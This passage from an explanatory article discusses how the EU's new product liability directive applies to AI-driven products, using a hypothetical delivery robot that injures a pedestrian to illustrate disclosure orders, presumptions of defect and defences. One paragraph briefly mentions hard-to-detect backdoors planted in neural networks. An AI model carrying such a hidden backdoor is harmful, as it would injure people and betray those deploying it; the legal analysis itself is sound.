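The directive's first remedy is disclosure. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also require the evidence in an understandable form, which matters here because a claimant could learn nothing from a file of two billion weights.

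The second remedy is a set of presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

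A further presumption applies when, even after disclosure, a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant can show that the defect or link is at least likely, the court must presume it. According to the directive's recitals, a claimant can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

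### A pedestrian who cannot say why the robot moved

Suppose a delivery robot is standing beside a wall when a woman walks past. It reverses, knocks her down and breaks her wrist. She doesn't know why the robot moved, but she has a witness and a hospital record. Those should be enough to make her claim plausible, so she asks for the video, the motor commands, the software version and any messages between the robot and its remote operator.

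If the company refuses a court's order, the court presumes a defect. If the logs show the robot reversing into her on an empty pavement, she can argue that this was an obvious malfunction without having to find out whether a neural network, a hand-written rule or a bad sensor was responsible. But if the video shows that the robot had already stopped and she stepped backwards into it, her claim will probably fail.

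The complexity presumption matters most in a case between these two. Suppose the robot reversed to avoid a dog, and the company argues that any sensible machine would have done the same. The woman's expert suspects that the network ignored people behind the robot whenever something appeared in front, and wants to replay the recording with the dog removed or the woman in a different position. Disclosure covers evidence the company has, including documents it must compile from existing data. It is less clear whether a court could also order the company to run new experiments on its network. If the expert can't run them, the woman can cite that as an excessive difficulty, but she still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, such as other incidents with the same software version.

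The company might cite millions of safe deliveries. That record is relevant to how much safety people can expect from such robots, but it doesn't show what this robot did. The directive also sets no acceptable failure rate, so courts will have to decide in the first cases whether one bad choice by a generally safe network is a defect at all.

Another possible defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Even for an opaque network, this defence would be weak if a simple test would have exposed the fault, as with the braking network's response to a shadow, because it depends on what was discoverable and not on what the company happened to test. It could be stronger for a well-hidden backdoor, given what Goldwasser and colleagues proved about some of them. If the product was also defective, the company would not be less liable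 just because an outsider planted the backdoor. The directive lets countries restrict the defence for particular kinds of product, so the result may depend on where the accident happens.

A company cannot disclose a robot's planned path if it never recorded it, and the directive does not tell makers what to record. UN Regulation 185 will require some data storage in automated cars, and a new UN working group first met on 30 November 2026 to discuss better crash recorders for them. Those rules are for motor vehicles and probably won't apply to a robot on the pavement.

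The date of sale may decide the case, because the directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms. The robot in the Tallinn collision was already on the streets in October, so it falls under the older rules, which lack these presumptions. If a company installs a newly trained network in an old robot in 2027, a court may have to decide whether the new software counts as a separate product.

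Member states have until the same day to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A person can't normally sue a private company under a directive alone. If the woman's country is late, she has to rely on its existing law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Her lawyer would therefore have to check the national statute before asking for any log files.
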